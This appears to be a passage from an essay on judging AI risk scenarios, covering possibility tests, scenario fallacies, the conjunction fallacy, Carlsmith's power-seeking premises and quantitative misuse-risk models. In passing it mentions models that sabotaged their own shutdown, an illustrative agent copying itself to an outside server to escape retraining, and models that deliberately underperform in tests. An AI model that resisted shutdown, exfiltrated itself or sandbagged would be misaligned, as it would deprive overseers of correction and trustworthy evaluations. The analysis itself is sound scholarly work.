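Hansson's tests are still needed alongside Betz's statuses, because an open possibility may deserve no attention if countless alternatives are just as good. Nobody can strictly prove that the vaccine has never contributed to a single case of autism, so that possibility may remain open. Hansson dismisses it anyway, because in the same sense autism might come from riding a merry-go-round or eating ice cream with strawberries, and the vaccine might equally protect against it.

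The three statuses also make some familiar decision rules harder to apply. One rule for decisions without probabilities is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A planner who follows it has to decide whether to count the worst outcome that somebody has verified to be possible or the worst that anyone has put forward. Betz (2010) accepts in *What's the worst case?* that his scheme calls such standard rules into question.

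### What the word "plausible" adds

In *(Im)Plausibility2*, Nordmann treats "plausible" as a synonym for "seriously possible", a stricter standard than "feasible", which is itself stricter than "physically and technically possible". A technology that people could build is feasible only if it also fits the money, laws, infrastructure and public attitudes of a particular society. A feasible future is plausible if people can imagine it fairly easily and would not be greatly surprised by it. Horse-drawn public transport is feasible, because cities once had it, but it is not plausible today.

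Using the word therefore also makes a claim on people's attention, and Nordmann thinks that anyone who makes this claim takes on a burden of proof. Experts who assess the risks of reflecting sunlight away from the Earth imply that somebody might do it, and they should be ready to defend that even if their report is only about the consequences. By the same reasoning, a think tank that publishes a plan for a world without jobs has to explain why such a world is feasible.

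However, ease of imagining is a doubtful guide. A good thriller makes its events easy to imagine without making them any more feasible, and events that nobody has dramatised may seem implausible for that reason alone. Nordmann notes that much of what happened had once appeared implausible. It's safer to consider whether a future fits known constraints, which is the part of his definition that people can check.

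Nordmann's title refers to "plausibility squared", which involves two judgements, one about whether a future world will come about and another about what people would do in it. For example, it is plausible that if one model screened every applicant in the country, rejected people would buy forged employment histories. As in an if-and-then argument, a reader may accept this without questioning whether one model will screen everyone. Nordmann recommends removing the reference to the future. An author can present the world as purely imaginary and ask whether anybody would want it, or can treat the claim as an extension of the present and ask whether applicants already falsify their histories to get past screening software. He suspects that many claims would fail the second test, and adds that perhaps all of them should. That seems too strict for a claim like the one about employers sharing a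 model, which requires only that more of them buy a type of product already on sale.

### Are the tests hiding probabilities?

Both of Hansson's tests depend on judging that one outcome is "no less plausible" than another, and a sceptic may think that this just means "no less probable". Hansson answers in a note that the condition also holds when people cannot tell which outcome is more plausible, so they need not put either on a scale. The condition is meant to stop people from arguing from bare possibilities when better information is available.

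This answers the objection that the tests need numbers, since people can often compare two things without measuring either. But if ignorance counts as a tie, an opponent can cancel a real but poorly understood danger by inventing a benefit that people understand equally poorly. If someone says that AI could kill everyone, an opponent can reply that it could also save everyone from a future plague. To break the tie, either side has to offer evidence or a mechanism. The person warning of the danger could cite the experiments in which models sabotaged their own shutdown. The tests are therefore better at showing who still needs to provide evidence than at showing what is safe.

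Even the pistol case relies on more knowledge than Hansson's description suggests. The visitor has no reason to think that this pistol is loaded, but he knows that people load pistols and that a loaded one would kill him. If he knew nothing about guns, he would have no more reason to fear the trigger than a light switch.

Hansson (2004) argues in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that a decision based on experts' exact probabilities is still a decision under uncertainty unless one is sure that the figures are right, because experts have made mistakes before. *Evaluating the Uncertainties* (Hansson, 2016) gives the example of an influential American report from 1975, which predicted that a nuclear reactor would suffer core damage once in 20,000 years of operation. After about 15,000 reactor-years there had been ten such accidents, or one in 1,500, which is about 13 times the predicted rate.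 Anyone estimating the chance of disaster from a machine that nobody has built has less evidence than those engineers, who had working reactors to study.

### The dispute over possibilism

Climate scientists often run several models and treat agreement among them as a sign that a result is more probable. "Possibilists" say that such results should usually count only as things that could happen. Katzav defends this view in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science* (2025). Models share assumptions, so they can all be wrong together. Around 2010, for example, leading models could simulate a collapse of the Atlantic's overturning circulation this century only if they were given about ten times as much fresh water as the best estimates of what had caused past collapses. Nobody knew how far this weakness distorted the models' predictions. Katzav argues that if ten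 models show that something is possible, it is no more possible than if one model had shown it.

Dethier (2023), in *Against "Possibilist" Interpretations of Climate Models*, replies that possibilists discard knowledge. Models as far back as the 1970s did well at predicting how temperature would respond to greenhouse gases, so it would be strange to treat their results as mere possibilities. Climate scientists also use models to estimate how much past warming humans caused, whereas a consistent possibilist could say only that humans may have caused it.

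Dethier also argues that possibilists can say nothing about extreme outcomes that no model produces. Even if models were random draws from the true range of outcomes, it would take 14 of them to have an even chance of including an outcome with a probability of 5 per cent. On the same assumption, a set of five AI scenarios would include such an outcome less than a quarter of the time. Scenario writers do not draw at random and can include extremes on purpose, but a future's absence from a published set does not show that it is impossible.

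Katzav cites other critics who say that possibilists have to specify which of a model's predictions people should take seriously. He accepts that this is a problem for some definitions of possibility. If a thing counts as possible whenever nobody knows that it is ruled out, ignorance creates possibilities. For example, a six-year-old who knows little about computers could believe that the child next door hacks his offline game at night while the computer is switched off. Katzav considers Betz's requirement of consistency with everything known too demanding, because no climate study can test a prediction against all that knowledge.

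Katzav's own definition lies between these. He counts a claim as possible if nobody knows it to be false and it is consistent with knowledge that at least roughly captures how the subject works. Establishing this requires showing that circumstances and mechanisms like the real ones could bring the event about. He also allows for partial possibilities. Some deserve no attention, others deserve research but not yet practical action, and with others it is unclear whether anyone should act. This grading distinguishes events known to be unlikely from events that are poorly understood, whereas giving both a low probability would hide the difference. Scientists can give a supervolcanic eruption this century a low probability because they know such eruptions are rare. They do not yet know whether collapsing ice cliffs in Antarctica could add substantially to sea levels by 2100, so a low probability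 would imply knowledge they do not have.

Dethier's case is strongest where models have a record of success, as some AI forecasts do, such as those of computing capacity a year ahead. Katzav's is stronger for events with no precedent. The shared hiring model is a full possibility by his definition, because firms already do what each step requires. They buy software from the same suppliers, score applicants with it and reject those with low scores. An AI system that takes control of a country is harder to classify, but for now it fits best among the partial possibilities that deserve research. Experiments support an early step, resistance to shutdown, but nobody has shown that existing mechanisms could produce the later ones. The promise that AI will end scarcity also fits best in this group for now.

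## What errors recur in reasoning from scenarios?

People can draw bad conclusions even from scenarios that deserve attention. For example, a government may collect five well-researched AI scenarios and then treat the most likely one as certain, or assume that nothing outside the five can happen. *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning* (Betz, 2016) lists twelve such mistakes, with examples mostly from energy and climate policy. Betz defines a fallacy as an argument that its author believes is valid but whose conclusion does not follow from its premises. The conclusion may still be true, and an extra premise can often repair the argument, but somebody then has to defend that premise.

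### Numbers without a basis

Betz calls the first group probabilistic fallacies, which people commit when they put a number on an uncertainty that nobody can measure. One of these, the guru fallacy, is to accept a probability from experts without reason to think they are good at that kind of question. His examples are surveys in which climate scientists estimated, among other things, the chance that the currents carrying warm water into the North Atlantic would shut down. The surveys did not show that the scientists had the experience to judge this, and in one survey their probabilities were inconsistent.

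Some experts do deserve trust. Goodwin and Wright's *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events* describes research suggesting that experts judge well when a question falls within their daily work and they get regular feedback they can learn from. Weather forecasters meet both conditions, and for some kinds of weather their probabilities have been more accurate than statistical methods. Life insurance underwriters, however, may wait 20 years to learn that they misjudged a customer, and in one study they did little better than lay people.

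An AI researcher who estimates the chance of human extinction meets neither condition, because the question depends on governments and armies as well as on models, and there are no past cases for her to learn from. A newspaper that reports the median answer from a survey of such researchers as the size of the risk therefore commits the guru fallacy. So does an investor who cites one famous computer scientist's near-zero estimate as proof of safety. The researchers' reasons may be more useful than their numbers. Goodwin and Wright report an experiment in which forecasters who saw one another's reasons changed their forecasts less readily than those who saw only one another's numbers, but their changes tended to be improvements.

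The other mistake in this group, the frequency fallacy, is to treat the share of scenarios or models that agree as a probability. If four out of five published AI scenarios end badly, that does not make a bad ending 80 per cent likely, because their authors chose which futures to write about.

### Too few futures

People commit a possibilistic fallacy when they get the range of possible futures wrong, usually by making it too narrow. One example is comparing a policy with a single picture of what would happen without it, which Betz calls the one baseline fallacy. Before the German government adopted an energy plan in 2010, three institutes assessed several ways of keeping nuclear power stations open longer. They compared every option with the same future, in which the stations closed on schedule, even though nobody could predict exactly what that future would be like.

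One recurring error is to judge a policy against only one account of what would happen without it. Suppose a health ministry estimates that making doctors check every scan that AI reads would cost £300 million a year, because it assumes that hospitals would otherwise leave the work to software. If patients would have refused a diagnosis made without a doctor, hospitals would have kept their doctors anyway and the rule would cost almost nothing. People who argue about a pause in AI development make the same mistake when they compare it with only one alternative, whether an early cure for cancer or a catastrophe.

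The effect of the policy can depend on the baseline, and may even change direction. Doctors with plenty of time might catch the software's mistakes, while exhausted ones might overrule it when it was right. Analysts sometimes reply that the baseline doesn't matter because they only want to know what difference the policy makes. Betz calls this the ceteris paribus ("other things being equal") fallacy.

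A plan that works in every scenario considered, including extreme ones, could still fail in another. The German agency that oversees the electricity grid required planners to use four scenarios, two of them extreme, which were supposed to cover the whole range of probable developments. Betz calls this "reduction to extremes." Planners often get four scenarios by choosing two important uncertainties and giving each two outcomes, a method Goodwin and Wright describe, but ten uncertainties with two outcomes each would give 1,024 combinations.

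Extreme conditions also need not produce the worst results. If an AI reads 10,000 scans and gets 10 per cent of them wrong, doctors will distrust it and check everything. If they catch 95 per cent of its 1,000 mistakes, 50 will reach patients. If the AI gets 0.1 per cent wrong, only 10 mistakes will reach patients even if nobody checks. But if it gets 2 per cent wrong, doctors may trust it enough to stop checking, and then 200 mistakes will reach patients. A ministry that planned only for very poor and very good software would miss the case in which the most mistakes reach patients.

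The verificationist fallacy is treating something as impossible because nobody has shown it to be possible. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change based its range for future sea levels entirely on climate models that did not represent the melting of the polar ice sheets. Anyone who took the top of that range as the highest possible rise would have been wrong. The panel later gave upper bounds in addition to the models' projections.

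With safety tests, it is easy to mistake a failure to find something for proof that it does not exist. Testers who fail to get a model to plan a cyberattack have not shown that it cannot do so, since someone with better tools or more patience might succeed. Their failure is still evidence that the model cannot do it if they tried hard enough that they would probably have succeeded with a capable model, so they should report how hard they tried. People can also make this mistake about things they hope for. The lack of a proven method for controlling very capable AI does not show that no such method exists.

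People sometimes conclude that something can't happen because they have refuted every explanation they can think of for how it might. Betz calls this ignoring surprise. His example is the Large Hadron Collider's safety group, which argued that no consistent physical theory allowed microscopic black holes to be stable and swallow the Earth. Betz thinks the collider is presumably safe, but points out that there could be a theory nobody has thought of yet. The physicists' comparison of the collider's collisions with those of particles from space is better in this respect because it doesn't depend on a list of theories, provided the two kinds of collision are similar enough.

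A sceptic about AI takeover might show that software could not steal enough money, build a weapon or talk officials into giving up power. This would make a takeover less likely without ruling it out, because there may be other routes. A stronger argument would cover every route at once. For example, a model that cannot work for more than a few minutes without a serious mistake cannot carry out any plan that takes months. That argument would hold only while the model stayed that unreliable. People who fear a takeover, however, cannot count unimagined routes as evidence, because the mere possibility that such routes exist does not show that they do.

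The last fallacy in this group is to call an outcome possible merely because a simulation produced it. Betz objects that climate, energy and economic models all contain assumptions known to be false. He admits that this seems devastating for model-based scenario analysis, and that complex simulations may have no role in it. Dethier's reply to the possibilists applies here too, since climate models have predicted warming well despite their false assumptions. Models of AI's effect on economic growth have no comparable record, so Betz's objection is more convincing for them.

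### Choosing a convenient future

Even a complete set of scenarios can support a bad decision. In 2015 an auditor estimated that dismantling Germany's nuclear power stations would cost between €29.9 billion and €77.4 billion. The energy companies had set aside €38.3 billion, and the economics minister concluded from the report that this was enough. It covered the cheapest scenario, but the most expensive one would have left the companies €39.1 billion short. Betz calls this picking the scenario, and notes that people can justify any decision this way if the set is varied enough.

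Collections of AI scenarios are usually varied by design, so people can cite whichever scenario supports a policy they already favour. A minister who wants to subsidise data centres can cite the one with an economic boom, and an opponent can cite the one with mass unemployment. Planners can reasonably focus on the worst case, provided that they have compared the worst outcomes of all the options, including doing nothing.

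The other three decision-theoretic fallacies also occur in debates about AI:

- Certainty equivalence means planning as if the likeliest future were certain. A school system would commit this fallacy if it prepared for human-level AI in 2047, the median date in a survey, and ignored 2030 and 2070.
- Some people treat a measure as necessary because it appears in every scenario that reaches the goal. If every AI scenario with a happy ending includes an international treaty, perhaps the authors never tried to write one without it.
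- Others treat a possible goal as one that somebody can achieve. Betz notes that the number of sun-like stars in the galaxy may be even, but nobody can make it so. A story in which AI ends poverty by 2040 likewise does not show that any government could bring this about.

### Why added detail persuades

Adding an event to a scenario either lowers its probability or leaves it unchanged, because the probability that A and B both happen cannot be higher than the probability that B happens. But a detailed story tends to seem more likely than a vague one, so readers can avoid all twelve fallacies and still misjudge a scenario.

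People often judge a combination of two things to be more likely than one of them alone, an error that Tversky and Kahneman (1983) named the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. They described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second answer cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85 per cent of the students chose it.

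Some psychologists blame the wording, since readers might take "bank teller" to mean one who is not a feminist. This seems to explain part of the result. When students rated the two statements separately on a nine-point scale, 82 per cent rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. When the first statement said that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the movement, the figure fell to 57 per cent.

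Expertise did little to prevent this error. Tversky and Kahneman asked practising physicians to rank symptoms by how likely a patient was to have them. On average, 91 per cent ranked an unusual symptom combined with a typical one above the unusual symptom alone. Nearly all the physicians who were asked said they had not assumed that a listed symptom was the patient's only one.

The most relevant experiment for scenarios took place at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group gave an average probability of 0.14 per cent to a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983. The other group gave an average of 0.47 per cent to a Russian invasion of Poland together with such a suspension. The LessWrong post *Conjunction Fallacy*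 points out that the first group could not have read the shorter statement as "suspension but no invasion", because it never saw the longer one.

The longer story could not have been more likely than the shorter one, so at least one group's estimate was wrong. The experiment doesn't show which. Perhaps the mention of Poland reminded the second group of a danger that the first had overlooked, and 0.14 per cent was too low.

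A plausible cause or motive is especially persuasive. In another of the experiments, students who read about a businessman under police investigation thought it more likely that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police than that he had killed an employee at all. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people judge a story containing a cause and an effect partly by how likely the effect would be given the cause. To test whether the causal link mattered, they asked students whether a man was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55, and 58 per cent chose the second. When the man over 55 was somebody else, whose age could not explain the heart attack, only 29 per cent made the error.

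AI scenarios often link events by giving a cause or motive. Compare "An AI agent copies itself to an outside server" with "An AI agent learns that its company plans to retrain it, so it copies itself to an outside server." The second is a better story, but it is less likely because more has to happen. The writer has a good reason to include the motive, since readers can then ask whether software would act on it. However, the motive also makes the scenario easier to believe.

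People commit the conjunction fallacy much less often when they think about numbers of cases instead of probabilities. So a reader could imagine 100 futures in which an agent copies itself, and ask in how many it does so because of a plan to retrain it.

### What happens when people imagine the future

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely, even without a persuasive story. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. Explaining the imagined result had no further effect. The students knew the events were hypothetical, according to Kitzmann and Mistele in *The Availability Heuristic*.

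In a second experiment, students imagined either a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict a better record. Reading a single AI scenario may therefore change some expectations but not others.

People seem to judge by how easily examples come to mind. In *Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, mock jurors took the possibility of a coincidental DNA match more seriously when they could easily imagine other people who would match. This helped the defence, and being able to picture other outcomes could likewise help someone who doubts a prediction about AI. Asking for too many examples may have the opposite effect. Kitzmann and Mistele describe a study in which people asked to recall twelve occasions when they had been assertive considered themselves less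 assertive than people asked to recall six, apparently because the last few were hard to find.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested whether scenarios improve experts' forecasts. He had spent almost 20 years collecting political predictions, and had found that "foxes", who combine many ideas and change their minds readily, did better than "hedgehogs", who explain everything with one big theory. Collins recounts in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that Tetlock asked some of the experts whether Canada would break up, around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence. Their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to 1, as they should. He then asked them for the probabilities of more specific scenarios, which combined events such as a separatist election victory, a referendum result and an economic downturn. These added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 among the foxes.

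Tetlock ran a similar exercise on the Japanese economy. According to Econlib (2006), an economics website, the exercises led experts to raise their probabilities for events that did not happen, and the foxes who specialised in the topic made the largest errors. When the probabilities add up to more than 1, forecasters can scale them all down until they add up to 1. But Collins reports that the foxes did not return to their original answers, and that their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level.

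The loss of accuracy is weaker evidence than the probabilities that added up to 2.09, which would have been wrong whatever happened. Canada stayed together, so any exercise that made a break-up seem more likely would have made the forecasts worse. But Quebec rejected independence in 1995 by only about one percentage point, and if a few more people had voted the other way, the foxes' forecasts might have looked accurate.

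Hedgehogs, experts strongly committed to one theory, did better in these scenario exercises because they dismissed the odd scenarios. Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found that such experts were also more likely to reject the idea that history had nearly gone another way. Dismissing every strange possibility is a poor method because, although it avoids false alarms, it also rules out the strange possibilities that turn out to be real.

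Scenarios did help in a later study, which Tetlock co-authored. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned forecasters to about 45 minutes of training in scenarios, the same amount in probability, or no training. The forecasters then predicted world events from September 2011 to April 2012. Their errors were measured with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst possible ones. Scenario training produced better scores than no training, and probability training produced the best. Among people working alone, the average scores for forecasts made in a question's first week were 0.44 with no training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training.

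The scenario course taught people to think of new futures, but it also warned them against predicting too much change and against giving probabilities that add up to more than 1. The experiment therefore cannot show whether imagining futures helped or only the warnings did. Its questions stayed open for about three months on average, much less time than most AI scenarios cover.

Many planners who use scenarios never attach probabilities to them, so they avoid Tetlock's problem. They hope instead that the exercise will prepare an organisation for surprises. Goodwin and Wright, writing after the financial crisis of 2008, found only one study of whether scenario planning improves a company's performance. Only 47 firms had answered its questionnaire, and Goodwin and Wright considered that too few for even a tentative conclusion. One of the two had also helped to run a scenario exercise for the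 mortgage business of a large European bank, months before the crisis in risky American home loans. The directors showed no awareness of anything that could cause such a crisis, and the bank was considering making more of these loans itself.

### Multiplying the steps

A detailed scenario can seem likely because each of its steps does, but multiplying the steps' probabilities can correct that impression. Suppose a scenario describes, in ten steps, how an AI system that runs a power grid causes a week-long blackout. If each step is 80 per cent likely once all the earlier ones have happened, the chance that the whole scenario comes true is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent.

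The chance of a blackout may be higher than 0.11, because a blackout could happen in other ways. Suppose there are five independent routes to one, including a faulty update and a hacked control system, and each has a probability of 0.05. The chance of at least one happening is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 0.23. If a critic completely refutes one route, the chance falls to 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 0.19. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people who judge probabilities from scenarios tend to favour an outcome that needs a series of likely steps over an equally probable one that can come about in many unlikely ways. Readers may therefore believe one vivid story too readily and worry too little about the outcome it describes.

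But the routes may not be independent. If all five depend on the grid company giving software full control, a law against this would close them all. At the extreme, if all five happened in exactly the same circumstances, the probability of at least one happening would be only 0.05.

The best-known attempt to multiply the steps for AI comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, he divided the danger into six premises and estimated the probability of each on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

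| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their situation | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use such systems | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still seem attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
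| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost its power | 40% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5 per cent. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

His premises are much broader than the steps of a story. The fourth covers any way of seeking power that does enough damage, so finding a flaw in one scenario does not refute it. But the total leaves out other kinds of catastrophe, such as those people might deliberately cause with AI.

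Small changes in the premises' probabilities have a large effect on the result. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points would make the product about 12 per cent, and lowering each by ten points would make it about 2 per cent. Goodwin and Wright think the main benefit of splitting up a rare event is that the events leading to it may be common enough for statistics. There are hardly any statistics for Carlsmith's premises, but dividing up the estimate does show readers where they disagree with him, which a single figure of 5 per cent would not.

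Some critics think that multiplying the probabilities of successive stages makes the result too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him a 50 per cent chance at each, and arrived at about 2 per cent. Trump won. One result cannot refute a 2 per cent forecast, but the reasoning has a weakness, because a candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than he first seemed.

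An invented case shows how much this can matter. Suppose a candidate must pass six stages to win. He is equally likely to be strong, with a 95 per cent chance of passing each stage, or weak, with a 5 per cent chance. His chance of passing the first stage is therefore 50 per cent. Someone who used that figure for all six would give him a 1.6 per cent chance of winning. His real chance is about 37 per cent, nearly all of it from the possibility that he is strong. People may also be reluctant to call any stage 98 per cent likely, and a little unnecessary caution at each stage compounds. Some may include a stage that isn't necessary for the outcome.

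Carlsmith's probabilities are meant to be conditional on the earlier premises, so he avoids the simplest form of the mistake. Such probabilities are still hard to estimate. For the fifth premise, he has to imagine a world in which AI systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage. Those systems are probably powerful and the safeguards weak, which makes disaster more likely. But governments would also be alarmed, which makes it less likely, and there is no formula for weighing these effects against each other.

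Splitting the safe outcome into many steps that must all succeed can make a risk look too high. *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that survival, rather than ruin, requires many things to go right. If humanity needs ten safeguards to hold, and each is 80 per cent likely to hold when the earlier ones have, its chance of survival is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, the same as for the blackout story. Anyone who estimates a risk this way can check for bias by also estimating the chance of avoiding the catastrophe. The two probabilities should add up to 100 per cent, so if they are 5 per cent and 11 per cent, at least one is too low.

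## How can a risk be analysed before any harm has happened?

Analysts can study a harm that has not happened yet by setting out the steps that would lead to it, finding evidence for each step, and comparing the result with what already happens. In an invented example, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to trick companies in one city into sending them money, usually by posing as a director on the telephone. They succeed 2 per cent of the time and take $50,000 with each success, so the companies lose $1 million a year. If the criminals used AI to copy the directors' voices, an analyst expects that they would make 1,500 attempts a year, because each call would take less work, and succeed 3 per cent of the time, because the calls would be more convincing. Annual losses would rise to $2.25 million, so AI would add $1.25 million.

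This is better grounded than a warning that AI could cause widespread fraud. The analyst has named the criminals, their method and their victims. She has also described how the software would lead to the loss, so a critic can dispute a particular step, such as whether clerks would fall for a copied voice. Her baseline is the $1 million that companies already lose. She still needs evidence for each step, such as police records of past attempts and tests of how often a copied voice fools a clerk.

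She should also state a range. If the success rate with AI could be anywhere from 2 to 5 per cent, the added loss is between $0.5 million and $2.75 million. If the number of attempts could also be anywhere from 1,000 to 3,000, the range widens to between zero and $6.5 million.

Finally, she should say what would change her mind. Her central estimate implies 45 successful frauds a year instead of 20. If criminals have had the software for a year and companies report only 22 frauds, chance is unlikely to explain the shortfall, and she should lower her estimate unless the companies have improved their defences.

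### The marginal risk framework

The $1.25 million is the marginal risk, the harm a technology adds beyond what existing means make possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues built a framework around this comparison in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Open foundation models are general-purpose AI models with weights (the numbers learned in training) that anyone can download. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot withdraw them or monitor how they are used.

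The framework has six steps, adapted from computer security. Kapoor and colleagues tried it on two kinds of misuse: finding flaws in software to attack it, and turning photographs of real people into sexual images without their consent.

1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst says who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources. The people who look for software flaws range from lone hackers to governments, while those who make the images are mostly individuals targeting celebrities or people they know.
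2. **Describe the risk without open models.** Attackers have long had automated tools for finding flaws. People have long made fake sexual images with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 of them by 2020.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Software companies use several layers of protection and pay outsiders to report flaws. Social media platforms can remove known images.
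4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open models to find flaws. With the images, they found documented victims. Someone can adapt an open model to depict a particular person, after which people without any expertise can use it.
5. **Consider how hard it would be to defend against the added risk.** Software companies can use the same models to find and mend flaws first. Image models are harder to deal with because they can run on a phone, so the authorities can only pursue those who distribute the images or the specially adapted models.
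6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The analysis of software flaws assumes that defenders will keep their better access to the best tools, and that improving models will not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added little risk in the first case and considerable risk in the second. The last step matters most for a reader today because a low rating from early 2024 is valid only if its assumptions still hold.

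Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the framework and found six incomplete. The four on targeted scam emails, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons contained no evidence of marginal risk. The biological study had shown that a model could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but the same information was on the internet. Two studies published in early 2024 found that access to a language model did not significantly improve on access to the web, though those results apply to the models of the time. Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete study may still be correct, but it cannot show by itself that open models increase the danger. They think the gaps help explain why the debate had become so bitter, since researchers were analysing different steps under different assumptions.

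Other researchers soon took up the framework. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI, restates its steps. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) applies it to AI in web search, where the natural baseline is an ordinary search engine. It also notes that the framework lists steps but gives no exact criteria for assessing them, so two analysts could complete all six steps and still disagree about whether the evidence is sufficient.

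The choice of baseline can also hide a danger. Suppose each of ten successive models raises losses from fraud by 5 per cent over the one before. Each release looks harmless, but together they raise losses by 63 per cent. An analyst can avoid this by comparing every model with the same starting year, though that will get harder. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that as criminals build AI into their work unnoticed, there will be fewer records of what they can do without it.

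Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework doesn't compare the risks of releasing a model with the benefits, and that it can't be applied to dangers nobody has thought of. They left out scenarios in which AI takes over, which they call speculative. Those scenarios have no existing level of risk to compare with, because no AI has ever taken over.

### Putting a number on each step

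AI companies usually decide whether a model needs extra safeguards by testing what it can do. A test may show that a model can write malicious software, but the damage also depends on how many criminals would use it, whom they would attack and how well the victims defend themselves. SaferAI, a research organisation, has tried to supply these missing links. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe its method, which also has six steps:

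1. Choose scenarios that represent a wider class of attacks.
2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success.
3. Estimate these quantities for attackers without AI.
4. Choose benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for testing AI, that are relevant to the attack.
5. Ask experts how the quantities would change if attackers had a model that could complete a given benchmark task.
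6. Combine the answers by simulation.

The fifth step is an expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting estimates from specialists. An expert might estimate how likely a criminal gang would be to develop a certain kind of malicious software if it had a model that can only just complete a particular coding task. She gives the lowest and highest plausible values, her best guess, and her confidence that the true value lies between the extremes. The experts then discuss their reasons and answer again.

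In the simulation, a computer picks one value for each quantity from the range the expert considered plausible. In the fraud example, it might pick 1,380 attempts and a success rate of 3.6 per cent, which gives a loss of about $2.5 million. The computer repeats this thousands of times, and the spread of the results shows how uncertain the total loss is.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur scam emails to espionage by the most capable states. The researchers approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts estimated only one scenario, in which criminals lock the files of a small or medium-sized company and demand a ransom. That scenario alone required about 50 estimates from each expert in each round. For the full set of scenarios,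 the researchers had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds, and a human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

The researchers estimated that the best AI of autumn 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in the one about amateur scam emails. The estimated damage rose further when they assumed an AI that could complete every task in the benchmarks. AI has advanced quickly since then, so the higher estimates may already be more relevant.

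In the other two scenarios the expected damage fell. The simulated experts said that AI tools might get in the way of skilled attackers, but the fall was at least partly an artefact, because they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline estimates did. When most attacks do little damage and a few do a great deal, the average depends heavily on those few, and a narrower range can leave them out.

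In the ransom scenario, the estimated risk depended heavily on whether human or simulated experts answered. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. These differences multiply, so the human experts' estimates of the total increase in risk were in some cases more than ten times as large. The human answers were not always sensible either. One expert estimated a third as many attackers with AI as in the baseline, apparently without having looked at the baseline.

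Murray and colleagues rightly advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. The comparisons are more useful, because a company can use them to see which stage of an attack AI is likely to make easier. In the fraud example, requiring clerks to ring the director back might hold the success rate at 2 per cent. That would cut the added loss by $0.75 million, even if attempts still rose to 1,500.

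The method mostly covers attacks that resemble past ones, and it probably underestimates rare, enormous losses. It also assumes that the benchmark results are accurate. If testers do not try hard enough, or if models deliberately perform badly in tests, every estimate will be too low. Murray and colleagues do not claim that the method works for slower, more diffuse harms, such as job losses.

A numerical prediction can be shown to be wrong, which is an advantage over a warning that AI will "significantly" increase crime. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and actual damage stays the same, the model needs correcting. One of the nine scenarios already implies a testable prediction that once AI can complete every task in the benchmark BountyBench, gangs that both lock and steal a company's files should attack so much more often that security firms would notice. Even then, it might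 be hard to tell which AI model was responsible, because AI models and criminal habits change at the same time.

### When experts are the main evidence

Analysts of cybersecurity risk can draw on decades of records, although attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often don't disclose attacks. Nobody has a comparable record of biological attacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) concludes that estimates of biological risk have to rely more on experts' reasoning about attacks that have never taken place. It recommends panels that include specialists in biological weapons and in defence against them, because someone who can interpret a benchmark may not know how hard it is to build a weapon.

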